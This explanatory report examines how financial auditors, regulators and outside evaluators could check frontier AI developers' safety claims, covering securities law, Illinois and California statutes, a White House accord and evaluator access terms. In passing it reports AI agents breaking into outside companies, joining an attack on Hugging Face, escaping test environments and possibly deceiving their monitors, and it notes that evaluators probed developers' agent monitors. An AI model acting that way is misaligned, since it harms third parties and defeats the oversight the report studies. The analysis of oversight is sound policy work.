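Auditors also examine what happens between the end of the year and the date of their report. If the developer settles with the freight company for $150 million on 10 February, it must record the $150 million in the year that has just ended, because the break-in happened before 31 December. If another agent breaks into another company on 10 January, the developer does not change the old year's figures, and it must describe the break-in in a note only if the accounts would be misleading without it.

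A share sale involves less checking of recent months than a yearly audit. National Law Review noted that Anthropic's June accounts would generally have been too old to use from 13 November, so the company had to add figures through the end of September. Such part-year figures are normally unaudited. Auditors usually give the underwriters a "comfort letter" about them, but the letter covers numbers from the accounting records, not what the company says about its safety. Khaleej Times reported that people close to the offering also complained of a compressed timetable and rushed approval of documents. The audit of the full year 2026 will probably be the first to cover the months in which Anthropic's models entered outside systems.

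### When an incident may have broken the law

Section 10A of the Securities Exchange Act, which Congress added in 1995, requires auditors to design procedures to detect illegal acts that directly and materially affect the figures in the accounts. Tax evasion does so because it changes the tax the company owes. An illegal break-in affects the accounts only indirectly, through later fines or damages, so auditors do not have to search for one.

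If they come across evidence of an illegal act anyway, they must take these steps:

1. **Assess it.** The auditor decides whether an illegal act probably occurred and what it might cost, even if the sum looks small.
2. **Tell the company.** The auditor informs managers and makes sure that the board's audit committee knows, unless the matter is clearly inconsequential.
3. **Warn the full board.** This applies if the act has a material effect on the accounts, the company has not dealt with it properly, and the auditor expects to resign or change the audit opinion as a result.
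4. **Go to the SEC.** The board has one business day to notify the SEC. If it fails to, the auditor must send the SEC its own report within another business day.

The SEC treats these reports as confidential, so shareholders may learn of one only if the SEC later brings a case.

The break-in at the freight company might not get past the first step, because the main federal law against hacking punishes intentional access and the developer could say that nobody intended its agent to enter a real company's system. If the incident met SB 53's narrow definition, failing to report it would be a clearer violation. The maximum penalty of $1 million could not be material to a company of this size, but the auditor would still have to make sure that the audit committee knew about the violation unless it was clearly inconsequential. Directors might then hear about the incident from the auditor before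 their own managers told them.

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which sets audit standards for listed companies and inspects audit firms, tried to expand these duties. In June 2023 it proposed that auditors identify the laws whose violation could materially affect a company's accounts, including indirectly through fines and damages, and look for signs that the company had broken them. At an AI developer, these would probably have included computer-crime, privacy and AI safety laws. Audit firms objected that accountants would have to make legal judgements, at great expense to their clients.

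On 18 November 2024 the PCAOB announced that it would take no further action that year on its 2023 proposal on noncompliance with laws and regulations (Ho, 2024, *PCAOB Sets Aside Noncompliance With Laws and Regulations for Now*). The project then stopped and the proposal never took effect, so the older, narrower duties still apply. In 2026 the PCAOB asked the public whether it should return to the subject, with comments due by 7 August (Thomson Reuters, 2026, *PCAOB Seeks Public Input on Standard Setting Priorities for the First Time*).

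Lynn Turner, a former chief accountant of the SEC, saw the project's suspension as part of a pattern in which audit firms prevail over investors, according to Thomson Reuters' *In a Win for Audit Firms, PCAOB Withdraws Transparency Rules*. The PCAOB has also become less active in punishing bad audits. In 2025, it completed 28 cases over audits before its chair, Erica Williams, left in July, and five in the rest of the year, according to Cornerstone Research's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) Enforcement Activity* (2026). Some slowdown is normal when a regulator changes leaders, but the new leadership has also proposed dropping a requirement that the largest audit firms have an outsider evaluate their quality controls, according to Corso's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules* (2026).

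### What the auditor tells shareholders

Most of what auditors learn stays between them, the managers and the audit committee. The main exception is a critical audit matter, which the auditor must describe in the published audit report. This is an issue that the auditor raised, or was required to raise, with the audit committee. It must also relate to material accounts or disclosures and have required especially difficult judgement. The auditor explains why the judgement was difficult and how the audit dealt with the issue.

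The freight company's claim could qualify because the developer might owe up to four times the auditor's threshold. A much more alarming break-in would not qualify if nobody was likely to claim money for it.

Ernst & Young audits Alphabet and Meta, and has named possible losses from lawsuits and investigations as a critical audit matter at both. Deloitte, which audits Microsoft, has named revenue and uncertain tax positions. Neither auditor named AI safety in its reports on the 2024 accounts. If an incident in 2026 led to a serious claim, Alphabet's and Meta's shareholders should look for the claim under possible losses in the audit reports due in early 2027.

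PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) audits SpaceX. In May 2026, SOC Investment Group, an adviser to union-affiliated pension funds, asked the SEC to ensure that PwC remained independent, according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions*. PwC became the first reseller of OpenAI's ChatGPT Enterprise in 2024. Auditors are not allowed to have close business relationships with the companies they audit, so PwC would probably have to give up that arrangement to become OpenAI's auditor. Other large accounting firms have partnerships with AI developers too, which may leave some developers with few firms to choose from.

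OpenAI has published no group accounts, and Deloitte's role at its Irish subsidiary does not establish who audits the whole group. A registration statement must name the auditor in its "Experts" section, so Anthropic's shareholders can look there. Under Section 11, the auditor is liable to them for the audited accounts but not for the rest of the document. Auditors of "emerging growth companies", a category of newly listed companies, need not report critical audit matters. Anthropic is too large to qualify, so its auditor must report any that arise.

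Auditors need only read the rest of an annual report and consider whether anything in it is materially inconsistent with the accounts. If the invented developer writes in its business section that no agent has ever left a test environment, while a note to the accounts describes the freight company's claim, the auditor should object. Without such a note, the auditor may have nothing to compare the sentence with, and does not have to ask the engineers whether it is true. This duty does not cover system cards and blog posts, because companies publish them separately.

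SpaceX's prospectus shows how much the accounts can leave out. Bloomberg Government reported that the 3 June version did not mention that most of xAI's co-founders had left between February and late March. Their departures may have mattered a great deal to someone investing in xAI's research, but PwC could correctly approve accounts that did not mention them.

Shareholders can also learn from an auditor's departure. The company must report the change on Form 8-K and describe any recent disagreement over accounting, disclosure or the scope of the audit that was serious enough for the auditor to mention in its report if unresolved. The company must describe these disagreements even if they were resolved. The auditor must then say in a public letter whether it agrees with the company's account. An auditor who suspects that managers are hiding something can therefore alert investors by resigning,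 though the letter may be only a few lines long.

### Controls over the accounts and controls over disclosure

Large listed companies also get an auditor's opinion on their internal control over financial reporting, which means the procedures that keep the accounts reliable, such as requiring a second person to approve large payments. Disclosure controls, which carry information to the people who decide what to publish, are broader because they also cover non-financial facts.

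Disclosure controls matter more for safety incidents, but auditors give no opinion on them. The chief executive and chief financial officer evaluate these controls and publish their conclusion in every annual and quarterly report. Engineers at the invented developer know about the break-in on 20 October. If the company's lawyers still haven't heard about it when the company publishes a quarterly report on 5 November, its disclosure controls may have failed, even if every figure in the report is correct.

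Anthropic's managers must give their first conclusion on disclosure controls in the company's first annual report, due by 31 March 2027. Newly listed companies may omit an assessment of their financial controls from their first annual report. Under current rules, Anthropic's auditor will give its first opinion on those controls in the annual report for 2027, due by 29 February 2028, and SpaceX is on the same timetable. If the SEC adopts its plan to lighten the duties of newly listed companies for five years, both companies could delay that opinion until early 2032.

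The SEC has punished companies for weak disclosure controls without proving fraud, and two of its cases closely resemble a developer's likely failures:

- **First American (2021).** A journalist told this title insurer that its website had exposed more than 800 million images of documents, some with Social Security numbers. Its security staff had found the flaw months earlier, but the executives who approved its public statements did not know that. The company paid about $488,000.
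- **R.R. Donnelley (2024).** An outside security contractor sent this printing company warnings of an attack. The SEC found that the company had no adequate way to get such warnings to the managers responsible for disclosure. It paid just over $2.1 million, partly over a separate charge about its accounting controls.

In 2023 the video game company Activision Blizzard paid $35 million to settle SEC charges that it had no system for collecting and assessing complaints of workplace misconduct, and that it had broken a whistleblower rule. The SEC did not show that investors had been misled about the complaints. It could use the same reasoning against a developer that told investors its business depended on safe models but had no system for gathering reports of incidents.

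The SolarWinds case made this harder. In 2024 the judge dismissed most of the case, including the claim about disclosure controls. SolarWinds had a system for passing serious incidents upward, and the judge held that misjudging two of them did not show that the system was badly designed. OpenAI's managers misunderstood their agents' messages before the Hugging Face attack. A listed company could defend a similar mistake in the same way, though repeated mistakes would be harder to defend.

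As of late November 2026, the SEC under Paul Atkins does not appear to have brought another case against a company over disclosure controls alone. But the rule is still in force, and the SEC generally has five years to seek a penalty, so its next leaders could act on a failure from 2026.

### Whether to widen the audit

Investors have long asked auditors to check more than the accounts. In 2019 Donald Brydon, who led a review for the British government, recommended extending audits to other information that people rely on. The government later drafted rules that would have made the largest companies say which of their other disclosures they planned to have checked. It withdrew the draft rules in October 2023 after companies objected to the extra reporting.

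Auditors are good at checking whether a list is complete, and they could do this for a developer's register of incidents. They could also check how long each serious incident took to reach the board. The usual objection is that accountants lack the competence to judge AI safety, which is true of most of the hard questions, such as whether an agent tried to deceive its monitors, but not of these checks.

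Suppose that in one year the developer's monitoring tools raised 10,000 alerts that belonged in the register, and staff failed to enter 5% of them. An auditor who traced 60 of the alerts, chosen at random, would have a 95% chance of finding at least one that was missing. This would be a good test for general carelessness. But if staff had left out only ten alerts, the auditor would have just a 6% chance of finding one, and the worst incident of the year might be among the ten. Auditors would also need to look in likely places, such as contractors' emails and the days around unexplained outages. They would still miss any incident that no tool or person had noticed.

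Cost is a weaker objection here than it was to the PCAOB's proposal, which would have applied to thousands of companies with very different legal risks. Only a few companies train frontier models, and a developer that spends billions of dollars on computing can afford a few more weeks of an auditor's time.

The most serious problem is that an auditor's opinion could give investors false comfort. Ernst & Young approved the accounts of the German payments company Wirecard for years before €1.9 billion of its reported cash turned out not to exist. If investors can trust an auditor's opinion on cash too much, they could easily take an opinion on an incident register as proof that the models are safe. A separate report with a narrow title that stated what the auditor did not test would reduce this risk. Safety auditors, who have the technical training, could judge how serious the incidents were.

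Managers might also keep the register short by defining incidents narrowly. Google did not classify Gemini's break-ins as misalignment, so an auditor could have judged a register of misalignment incidents complete even if it left them out. A financial auditor can test a list only against a definition of what belongs on it, and frontier developers do not yet share a definition of an incident.

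## Independent audits of safety claims

A financial auditor can check whether a list of safety incidents is complete, but someone who understands the models has to judge how serious the incidents were. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI opened some of their internal records to outside researchers, and Illinois passed a law requiring yearly safety audits from 2028. People often call all of this auditing, but most of it lacks something investors would expect from an audit.

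### What makes an examination an audit

Suppose a developer tells investors that every serious incident in 2026 reached its board within three days. An outside audit of this claim would need:

- **Stated criteria.** The auditor needs a definition of "serious" and a rule for when the three days begin.
- **Sufficient evidence.** The auditor must look at logs and board papers, and cannot simply take managers' word.
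- **Independence.** The auditor should not lose money or future work by reporting bad news.
- **A level of assurance.** Readers need to know how hard the auditor looked.
- **A named recipient.** The report should state who may rely on it, which can later decide who may sue over it.

Accountants who examine something other than past accounts, such as a company's carbon emissions, commonly follow an international standard called ISAE 3000, which offers two levels of assurance. Reasonable assurance is the level given by the yearly audit of a company's accounts. The auditor gathers enough evidence to make a wrong conclusion unlikely and gives a positive opinion, for example that the board received reports of every serious incident in time. For limited assurance, the auditor does noticeably less work, often relying on questions to managers and a few checks, and concludes only that they found nothing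 to suggest the claim was wrong.

The two conclusions can sound alike to an investor but rest on very different amounts of work. In the invented example, the developer's staff failed to register 5% of its 10,000 alerts. An auditor who traced ten alerts would have a 40% chance of finding an unregistered one, and if none turned up, could honestly write that nothing had come to light. An auditor who traced 60 would have a 95% chance of finding one.

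Pre-release tests of models usually fall short of both levels. In June 2026, the nonprofit tester METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with access to the model's raw reasoning and to a version without the usual safeguards (METR, 2026). It worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what it published. METR disclosed both conditions at the top of its post so readers could allow for them, but an auditor whose client can block the report is not independent in the ordinary sense.

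### Annual audits in Illinois

Illinois's SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, is the first American law to make frontier developers hire a safety auditor. It covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The duty begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The auditor must have technical expertise in frontier AI safety, follow generally accepted auditing standards and assess the developer's internal controls as well as its compliance.

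The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* notes that neither may have a financial interest in the other, which would rule out an auditor that owned shares in the developer. The audit fee presumably does not count as a financial interest, since otherwise no paid auditor would qualify.

The law's best feature is the access it gives auditors. According to Wilson Sonsini, the developer must give them everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of documents it has published. Evaluators working in 2026 had no such legal right, and their access depended on what a developer agreed to.

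Law firms describe the scope of the audit differently. Skadden and Latham & Watkins write that it covers the developer's compliance with the Act in general. DLA Piper (2026), quoting the statute, limits it to the section on safety frameworks, and Wilson Sonsini reads it the same way. On the narrower reading, the auditor would not have to check whether the developer had reported every critical safety incident to the state, because the reporting duty is in another part of the law. The auditor might still examine incident handling as part of the framework, because California requires a framework to explain how the developer identifies and responds to such incidents, and the Illinois law largely follows California's.

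A good auditor could also compare the developer's incident list with concerns raised by employees. Large developers must run an anonymous channel for these concerns and give officers and directors a summary every quarter, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). If employees reported an escape from a test environment and the list omits it, the auditor can ask why.

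The auditor's report must describe any failure to comply and make recommendations. Investors get only a "high-level summary", which the developer must publish on its website within 30 days of receiving the report. The first summaries may not appear until late 2028 or early 2029. A bad finding could prompt the state's attorney general to act, but Wilson Sonsini's comparison with New York's law indicates that the Act expressly bars private suits.

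Cooley (2026) reasonably sees the law as a shift from making companies describe their safety processes to making them demonstrate that the processes work. But developers still largely choose those processes, so a company with an undemanding framework can follow it perfectly and receive a clean report.

### Verifiers and registered auditors in California

On 9 September 2026, California enacted two laws that regulate auditors but do not require any frontier developer to hire one. SB 813 requires the state's Government Operations Agency to set requirements for "independent verification organizations", which would assess AI models for developers that volunteer. The office of Senator Jerry McNerney, whose bill it was, said these organisations would need appropriate expertise and credible methods. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the agency has until January 2028 to certify the first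 organisation.

AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and imposes registration and related requirements on people who offer AI audits, according to *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments*, a law firm's summary. According to a California Legislature analysis, the California Chamber of Commerce and other opponents called an earlier version premature because there were neither comprehensive standards nor enough qualified auditors. They have a point, because a state can register auditors before anyone has agreed what they should check, and a developer could then advertise that a registered auditor had examined it. The registry would still help investors identify the auditor.

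### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX's AI business signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Donald Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the one-page accord is voluntary. Each company promised four layers of control: monitoring of its models, an internal team to check that the monitoring works, an outside examination, and an independent board committee that receives the results and makes sure problems are fixed.

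The accord allows the outside examiner to be an "auditor or evaluator", according to the text printed in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). A company can therefore keep its promise with a few weeks of model testing that accountants would not consider an audit. The accord names no common auditor or method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* pointed out, though the companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards.

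Officials and the companies added dates on 3 December. The companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and will aim to have a board committee review their compliance by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Four weeks is a short time to choose an auditor for work that has no agreed standard. Ernst & Young, which audits the accounts of Alphabet and Meta, published advice for directors in November, *What boards need to know about the White House Accord* (Smith, Link and colleagues, 2026). The firm would profit if boards concluded that they needed more assurance.

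| | Illinois, SB 315 | California, SB 813 and AB 1405 | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must a developer have an audit? | Yes, every year from 2028 | No | It has promised an outside assessment |
| Who chooses and pays? | The developer | The developer, if it volunteers | The developer |
| Guaranteed access | All materials reasonably necessary | Depends on the state's rules and the contract | None specified |
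| What investors can read | A high-level summary | Depends on the state's rules and the contract | Nothing, unless the company publishes it |
| After a bad finding | The attorney general can enforce the Act | No set consequence for the developer's models | The board committee should see that the problem is fixed |

### What outside investigators have examined

While legislators were writing these rules, a few research groups examined developers' internal records by agreement. In the best-known case, METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people could lose control of AI systems, published a report on 26 August about the agents' behaviour in the attack on Hugging Face. Investors could learn a good deal from it about the agents but very little about the managers, because OpenAI's response was outside the agreed scope.

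The investigators also depended on OpenAI for tools. They needed AI models to read so many records, and used about $400,000 of computing credits that OpenAI supplied free, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, an article reproduced by Senator Jerry McNerney's office. The model that read the records came from the same family as one that took part in the attack, so it might share the attackers' blind spots. This does not mean the results were wrong, but a later investigation could check a sample with another company's model.

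METR has also shown that a reviewer invited by the developer can publish an unwelcome conclusion. In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that its models posed little danger by automating AI research. METR (2026) reviewed the argument in May and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because Anthropic relied on a survey of model use with a small sample and loosely framed questions. According to METR's list of its publications, its staff also tried to defeat the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their own agents, in separate three-week exercises, and found new weaknesses at both companies.

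The report most relevant to investors appeared on 5 November, two weeks before Anthropic's shares began trading. METR reviewed internal data, interviewed staff, and concluded that Anthropic was developing its models about twice as fast as a year earlier (ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026)). Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of the findings and acknowledged that the company had redacted a lot. He said the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to speed up.

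That concern is reasonable, but the redactions removed some of the findings that most influenced METR's view of the risk, as METR disclosed in a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. An investor could learn what METR concluded but had to take much of the reasoning on trust.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

On 12 September Anthropic pledged to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised the same. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, both companies then sought significant control over what the evaluators could publish, though Anthropic later became more flexible.

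By late November the two companies had agreed quite different terms:

| Evaluator | What it can examine | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Internal systems, for six staff with company computers and offices; no customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Its findings, without approval; Anthropic may require narrow redactions, which METR may question publicly |
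| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report | Only what Anthropic approves |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, training data and monitoring records, for six staff over four months | Two reports; OpenAI may redact confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Tests of whether trained models behave as intended, for six weeks | No results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
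| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | General findings; its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

METR's arrangement at Anthropic comes closest to what an investor would want, because METR may publish findings on incidents and the company's practices, and Anthropic cannot veto them. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objected that six people cannot audit a frontier developer and will spend most of their time keeping up with its documents (Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*). He compared them with the much larger teams of examiners that regulators place in big banks. However, six people could check a list of serious incidents if they did not try to cover everything else.

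Anthropic's first choice of evaluator was Accenture, through its AI business Faculty. Anthropic pays for that work directly, and the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Evaluators argued in an open letter that nobody with other significant business with a developer should evaluate it. The rules for financial auditors already forbid such ties.

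OpenAI announced its four assessors, including METR, on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quoted the company's promise of "deep access", which covers source code, training data and monitoring systems where an assessment needs them. But Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the assessors cannot read employees' Slack messages to one another and must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with staff it has not approved in advance. OpenAI answered that the field has no standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

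Under its agreement, Apollo may publish important information from an employee interview only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how this limits its conclusions. Investors should look for such refusals in the reports, since they may be the only sign that an employee disclosed something important.

METR asked OpenAI for a broad survey of misbehaviour and for access to internal incidents, but got an assessment of a single large training run. As Mowshowitz observed in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, none of the four assessments tests whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. He welcomed the work but thought it fell well short of Altman's promise. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed, all closely involved in the Hugging Face investigation, argued that the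 terms make it easy for the company to keep things hidden. They have a grievance against OpenAI, but they know better than most outsiders what an evaluator would need to see.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in the same month. He called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, ITPro reported. OpenAI may dispute that number in court. An auditor with access to the company's incident records could check it, but OpenAI has not asked any of its assessors to do so.

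### The AVERI proposal

In January 2026, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) proposed a more ambitious plan in *Frontier AI Auditing*. Independent auditors would verify developers' safety and security claims and compare their practices with relevant standards. Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, runs the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which promotes such audits.

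The proposal would have auditors examine the whole company, because an accurate finding about one model can mislead people about the rest. An auditor might correctly approve the product customers use and never see a more dangerous model the company uses internally. Anyone who audited only OpenAI's public models in June 2026 would have missed the unreleased model that was mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack.

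Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs):

| Level | Length and rough cost | What the auditor sees | What the auditor can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Several versions of one system and a few internal documents | Undisclosed systems, gaps between policy and practice, any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Samples of logs, decision records, staff interviews, past incidents | Problems outside the samples, sophisticated fraud |
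| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models, staff, and internal messages about safety | Extremely sophisticated deception, tampered hardware |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records, checked by several teams with surprise inspections | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as an early goal for the most advanced developers. The upper two levels were not yet feasible when they wrote. The step from AAL-1 to AAL-2 matters most to an investor interested in incidents, because information on previous incidents first appears at AAL-2. At AAL-1 the auditor largely believes what the company says. In the paper's sample conclusion for that level, the auditors "found no evidence" of a dangerous ability, which resembles the negative wording of limited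 assurance under ISAE 3000.

METR's work at Anthropic seems to be at about AAL-2, with some of the access of AAL-3. OpenAI's assessors see unusually sensitive technical material but answer narrow questions, so their reports will provide little assurance about the company as a whole.

Cost is a poor objection to the plan. An AAL-2 audit would cost $1 million, about what Anthropic spent on computing every half hour in the first half of 2026.

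Safety tests are not yet reliable enough for an auditor to offer reasonable assurance that a model is safe. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that test results often reveal little about how a model behaves in other settings. Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher and one of the proposal's many contributors, said that evaluations become less accurate as AI systems become more complex. But no new science is needed to find out whether an incident happened, when managers heard about it and whether they told the board.

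Auditors can also be a security risk. A group that holds several developers' secrets is an attractive target, and METR disclosed that earlier in 2026 attackers had stolen one of its access keys and probed its systems. METR believed they had reached nothing sensitive. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors examine the most sensitive material on the developer's premises or on monitored computers. This would reduce the risk but make it easier for the developer to watch what the auditors look at.

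Many of the paper's contributors work for organisations that could gain from more auditing, including METR, Apollo, Transluce and the AI Underwriting Company, an insurance business. This potential conflict of interest is a reason to check their cost and feasibility estimates, but not to dismiss the plan, because they also know the practical problems best.

Under the proposal, a company could fix problems before the auditor's results came out. Its board would receive the full report, but the public might see only a redacted version or a summary. Giving the company time makes sense for safety, since the auditor wants the problem fixed, but an investor could read a favourable report without learning that the auditor had found a serious failure three months earlier.

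### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Brundage and colleagues want someone other than the developer to pay for audits at AAL-3. The best evidence that it matters who pays comes from factories in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Gujarat required heavily polluting plants to have private auditors measure their emissions, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a different system with the state's pollution regulator over two years, and published the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013).

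They studied 473 plants and randomly assigned 233 of them to the new system, in which:

- the researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random;
- a central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee, enough for proper measurements and a modest profit;
- other technicians repeated a random sample of the auditor's measurements;
- in the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

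The other 240 plants kept the old system. Their auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine dust in smoke, but the researchers' measurements put the figure at 59%. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit. Across all pollutants measured, about 29% of readings under the old system wrongly showed a plant to be within the limit. The new system cut this share by about 80%, to roughly 6%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the difference did not come from hiring better firms. Plants under the new system also reduced their pollution.

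Illinois and the White House accord both let the developer choose and pay its auditor, as Gujarat let industrial plants do before the trial. The comparison is limited because the researchers changed several things together, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from random assignment, central payment or the repeated measurements. AI test results are also harder to recheck than chimney readings, because a model may behave differently each time someone repeats a test. Records of a past incident are easier to recheck, because a second team can read the same logs.

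The market for audits is also different. In Gujarat, many small firms competed for cheap, routine audits, and a plant could easily replace an honest auditor. Few groups can evaluate a frontier model, and a developer that wants credibility needs a respected evaluator, which gives respected evaluators some bargaining power.

METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, although developers give it access and computing credits. Donors committed around $71 million to it in the six months to August 2026, so it can do without fees. But it still depends on developers for access, and one that disliked its findings could decline to invite it back. So far Anthropic has done the opposite, giving METR much deeper access five months after METR criticised its risk report. This is only one relationship, and Anthropic had strong reasons to look open just before selling shares. Accenture's position is much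 closer to that of Gujarat's old auditors, because Anthropic pays it and does other business with it.

A state could adapt the Gujarat system fairly cheaply. It could charge each large developer a fee, pay auditors from the pooled fees, and pick each year's auditor at random from a short list of qualified groups. A second group could then reread a random tenth of the logs. Random assignment would be awkward with only four or five qualified groups, some of which already work for the developers, but the pooled fees and the rereading would work even with two.

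### Whether investors can use the reports

Shareholders have no general right to receive a safety auditor's report. They can read what the developer or the evaluator publishes, but to see more they may have to inspect the company's records. The accord sends auditors' reports to a board committee, which could have the side effect of making them easier to obtain through an inspection demand in Delaware.

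An investor who relied on a careless safety audit would struggle to sue the auditor. In *Bily v. Arthur Young* (1992), California's highest court held that a financial auditor generally owes a duty of care only to its client. People the auditor meant to influence can sue over negligent misstatements, and anyone who reasonably relied on a deliberate lie can sue for fraud. If a court applied the same rules to safety auditors, most shareholders would have no negligence claim over a report addressed only to the developer's board.

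Buyers in a share offering could sue the auditor under Section 11, but only if it had agreed to be named as an expert in the registration statement. Few small nonprofits would accept that risk, because a single claim could exceed their total assets. A developer can also avoid needing the auditor's consent by leaving the audit out of its prospectus.

Investors therefore have a better claim against the developer for what it says about an audit. Suppose a listed company announces that independent auditors examined its safeguards but omits that they found unreported break-ins. This could be a misleading half-truth under Rule 10b-5, and the auditor's full report would be strong evidence that managers knew about the break-ins. The summaries Illinois will require should produce more statements of this kind. Investors would have no such claim over a summary that accurately describes a narrow audit,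 even if the year's worst incident fell outside the audit's scope.
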